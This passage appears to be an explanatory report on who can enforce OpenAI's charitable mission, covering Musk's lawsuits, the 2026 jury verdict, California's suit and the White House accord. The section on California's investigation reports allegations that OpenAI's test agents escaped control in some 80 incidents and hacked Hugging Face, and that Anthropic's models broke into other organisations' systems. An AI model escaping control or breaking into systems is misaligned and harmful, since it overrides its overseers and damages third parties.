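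The attorney general also decides whether to enforce the restructuring agreement with California. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between OpenAI's nonprofit and Bonta, acting for the people of the state, so a resident who thinks OpenAI has broken it can only ask him to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, did so in May 2026, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition also wanted him to make OpenAI produce documents about directors' possible conflicts of interest, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported.

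Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX directly in November 2026 to demand a pause in AI development, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. They will probably have to defend their standing before a judge considers the risks of AI.

### The request to declare GPT-4 to be AGI

Musk filed his first suit in a California state court in February 2024, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He alleged that the founders had agreed to build AGI for humanity's benefit and not for profit. He also asked the court to determine that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. In support, he cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of AGI. He argued that the board formed after Altman's return lacked the expertise to decide independently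 whether GPT-4 was AGI.

The court would have faced several legal problems before it could consider whether OpenAI's technology was AGI. Musk was not a party to Microsoft's licence, so he had to prove that OpenAI had made a separate promise to him, and he relied on emails and the founding certificate because there was no single signed agreement. Microsoft was a party to the licence but not a defendant, and courts are reluctant to take away the rights of a company that is not in the case to defend them. OpenAI had also given the decision about AGI to its nonprofit's board. A judge might have ordered the directors to consider the question, or overruled them if they had acted in bad faith, but deciding in their place would have been a much bigger step.

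The judge would then have had to interpret "most economically valuable work" and hear experts on whether GPT-4 outperformed people at it. Musk would probably have lost on this point because GPT-4 was hardly "highly autonomous". It mostly answered prompts and could not complete a long task alone. Even the Microsoft paper called it an incomplete version of AGI, and it later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test.

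Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no court ruled on any of these points. The claims he later took to trial did not address whether GPT-4 was AGI. Since October 2025, Microsoft's licence has covered AGI models anyway.

### The federal case

Musk sued again in federal court in August 2024. He later added Microsoft as a defendant and named Bonta, who asked the court to dismiss him from the case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Bonta cited, among other grounds, the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from many suits in federal court. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, but that preliminary ruling did not decide Musk's claims.

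The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI had accepted his money for a charitable purpose and then used it for something else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that the defendants had kept gains that in fairness they should give up, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

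OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and that it needed billions for computing power, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). In its 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI had also argued that nobody had diverted charitable assets, because the nonprofit received a stake that an independent valuation found to be worth as much as the assets it transferred to the for-profit in 2019. This answers an accusation that OpenAI gave the assets away, but a company can pay a fair price for a charity's technology and still use it in ways that neglect the charity's purpose.

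On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Because the ruling was only about timing, it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its mission or whether a donor may enforce one.

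The time limits were three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, they give cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022, which match those in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, three years before Musk added the company to the suit. Musk said he did not understand the extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. But the jury found that he had known of its restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

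Limits like these make it hard to challenge the gradual erosion of a mission. If a donor had sued when OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that capped profits and the nonprofit's control still protected the mission. A donor who waited to see whether those protections worked might have run out of time before Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, and long before OpenAI abolished the caps. Attorneys general can wait longer. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state ten years to enforce a charitable trust, though Bonta has since accepted a structure that builds on the 2019 one.

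Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. His company xAI took a separate case about trade secrets to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that summer. There appears to have been no appeal ruling in the mission case by the end of November. If Musk won an appeal on timing, he would normally get only another chance to argue the merits.

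Musk's suit has so far been more useful as a source of evidence than as a means of enforcement. It brought out the 2019 Microsoft contract, testimony about Altman's dismissal and Zico Kolter's account of the safety committee's delays. EyesOnOpenAI cited evidence from the trial when it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation.

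The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control, and that the company broke its internal policies and, for weeks, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

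According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems, which supports his point about the industry but does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

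Bonta wants a court to order proper monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the penalties would come to about $200,000, which is trivial for a company with quarterly revenue of $10 billion. If it instead counted each of a million misled users, they would come to $2.5 billion.

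A large award could conflict with Bonta's role in protecting the Foundation's charitable assets. The Foundation might have to pay part of the award, and its stake in the Group could lose value. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid most of that conflict and do more for public safety.

Neither of Bonta's legal claims depends on OpenAI's mission. To show a breach of the mission-only rule on safety, he would need evidence such as minutes showing that the safety committee learned of the escapes in June and let testing continue to protect a launch date. If nobody told the directors, the stronger complaint would be about their monitoring system.

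Other officials are investigating. Iowa is leading a coalition of 15 states seeking information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. These inquiries also concern harm to the public and consumers, and could lead to action without anyone deciding whether OpenAI has kept to its mission.

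### What the restructuring agreements add

A judge could much more easily decide whether OpenAI had kept a specific promise in the restructuring agreements, such as publishing an annual report, than whether it had benefited all of humanity. California can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, so their cost need not deter the state from reviewing a change in OpenAI's governance.

If OpenAI wanted to weaken the Foundation's special voting shares before a stock market listing, Bonta would have 21 days' notice. In that time he could hire a bank to value what the Foundation would lose and a governance specialist to explain the new voting rules. But if OpenAI ignored his objections, he would have to ask a court to stop the change, and three weeks is not long to prepare a case about a company of that size.

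Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff argued that the states' approval did not settle the matter. "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). An attorney general's decision not to object is not a court ruling that a restructuring was lawful, but in practice it removes the challenger with the clearest standing.

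### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

The accord's board committee adds little for OpenAI, which already has a committee that can halt releases and has promised two states to keep it. The accord matters more for companies such as Google and Meta, which have no controlling charity for an attorney general to protect. But if a company's auditor found that managers had hidden test results from the board, nobody could sue under the accord to make the company act.

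Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences if a company lies about keeping them. California's suit is partly about OpenAI's public assurances, and a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might face a similar case. However, this gives companies a reason to make their promises vague.

### Whether to leave the decision to directors

Directors can act much faster than courts. Musk's federal case took 20 months to reach trial, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in 75 days. By the time a court ruled on whether a model was AGI, OpenAI could easily have retired it. Directors can also question the engineers and order another test, whereas a judge has to rely on the evidence the two sides choose to present.

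Outsiders who sue may also have their own motives. Musk owned a competitor, and OpenAI told Bonta that its most powerful critics stood "to massively profit if OpenAI falters". States have interests too. The California Department of Justice said the concessions Bonta announced in 2025 included a commitment by OpenAI to stay in California, which benefits the state but has little to do with humanity as a whole. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might hesitate to slow an industry that helps fund the state.

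The best argument for outside enforcement is that OpenAI's directors dropped their December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control only after talks with the two attorneys general. Board chair Bret Taylor acknowledged the states' part in the change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told the paper that such interventions are rare and usually involve nonprofit hospitals. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise, and the business judgment rule protects almost any careful decision they make. If nobody outside can challenge them, their promise to put the mission first depends largely on their goodwill.

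Outside enforcers can review how a board made a decision more reliably than they can make the decision themselves. A judge would struggle to determine whether a model outperforms people at most work, but can find out whether managers reported an escape to the safety committee or whether a director with a conflict of interest voted. California is building up AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. That should help the state recognise an inadequate answer, but it would still need the committee's records to check how decisions were made, and Bonta's complaint is partly about how little OpenAI has handed over.
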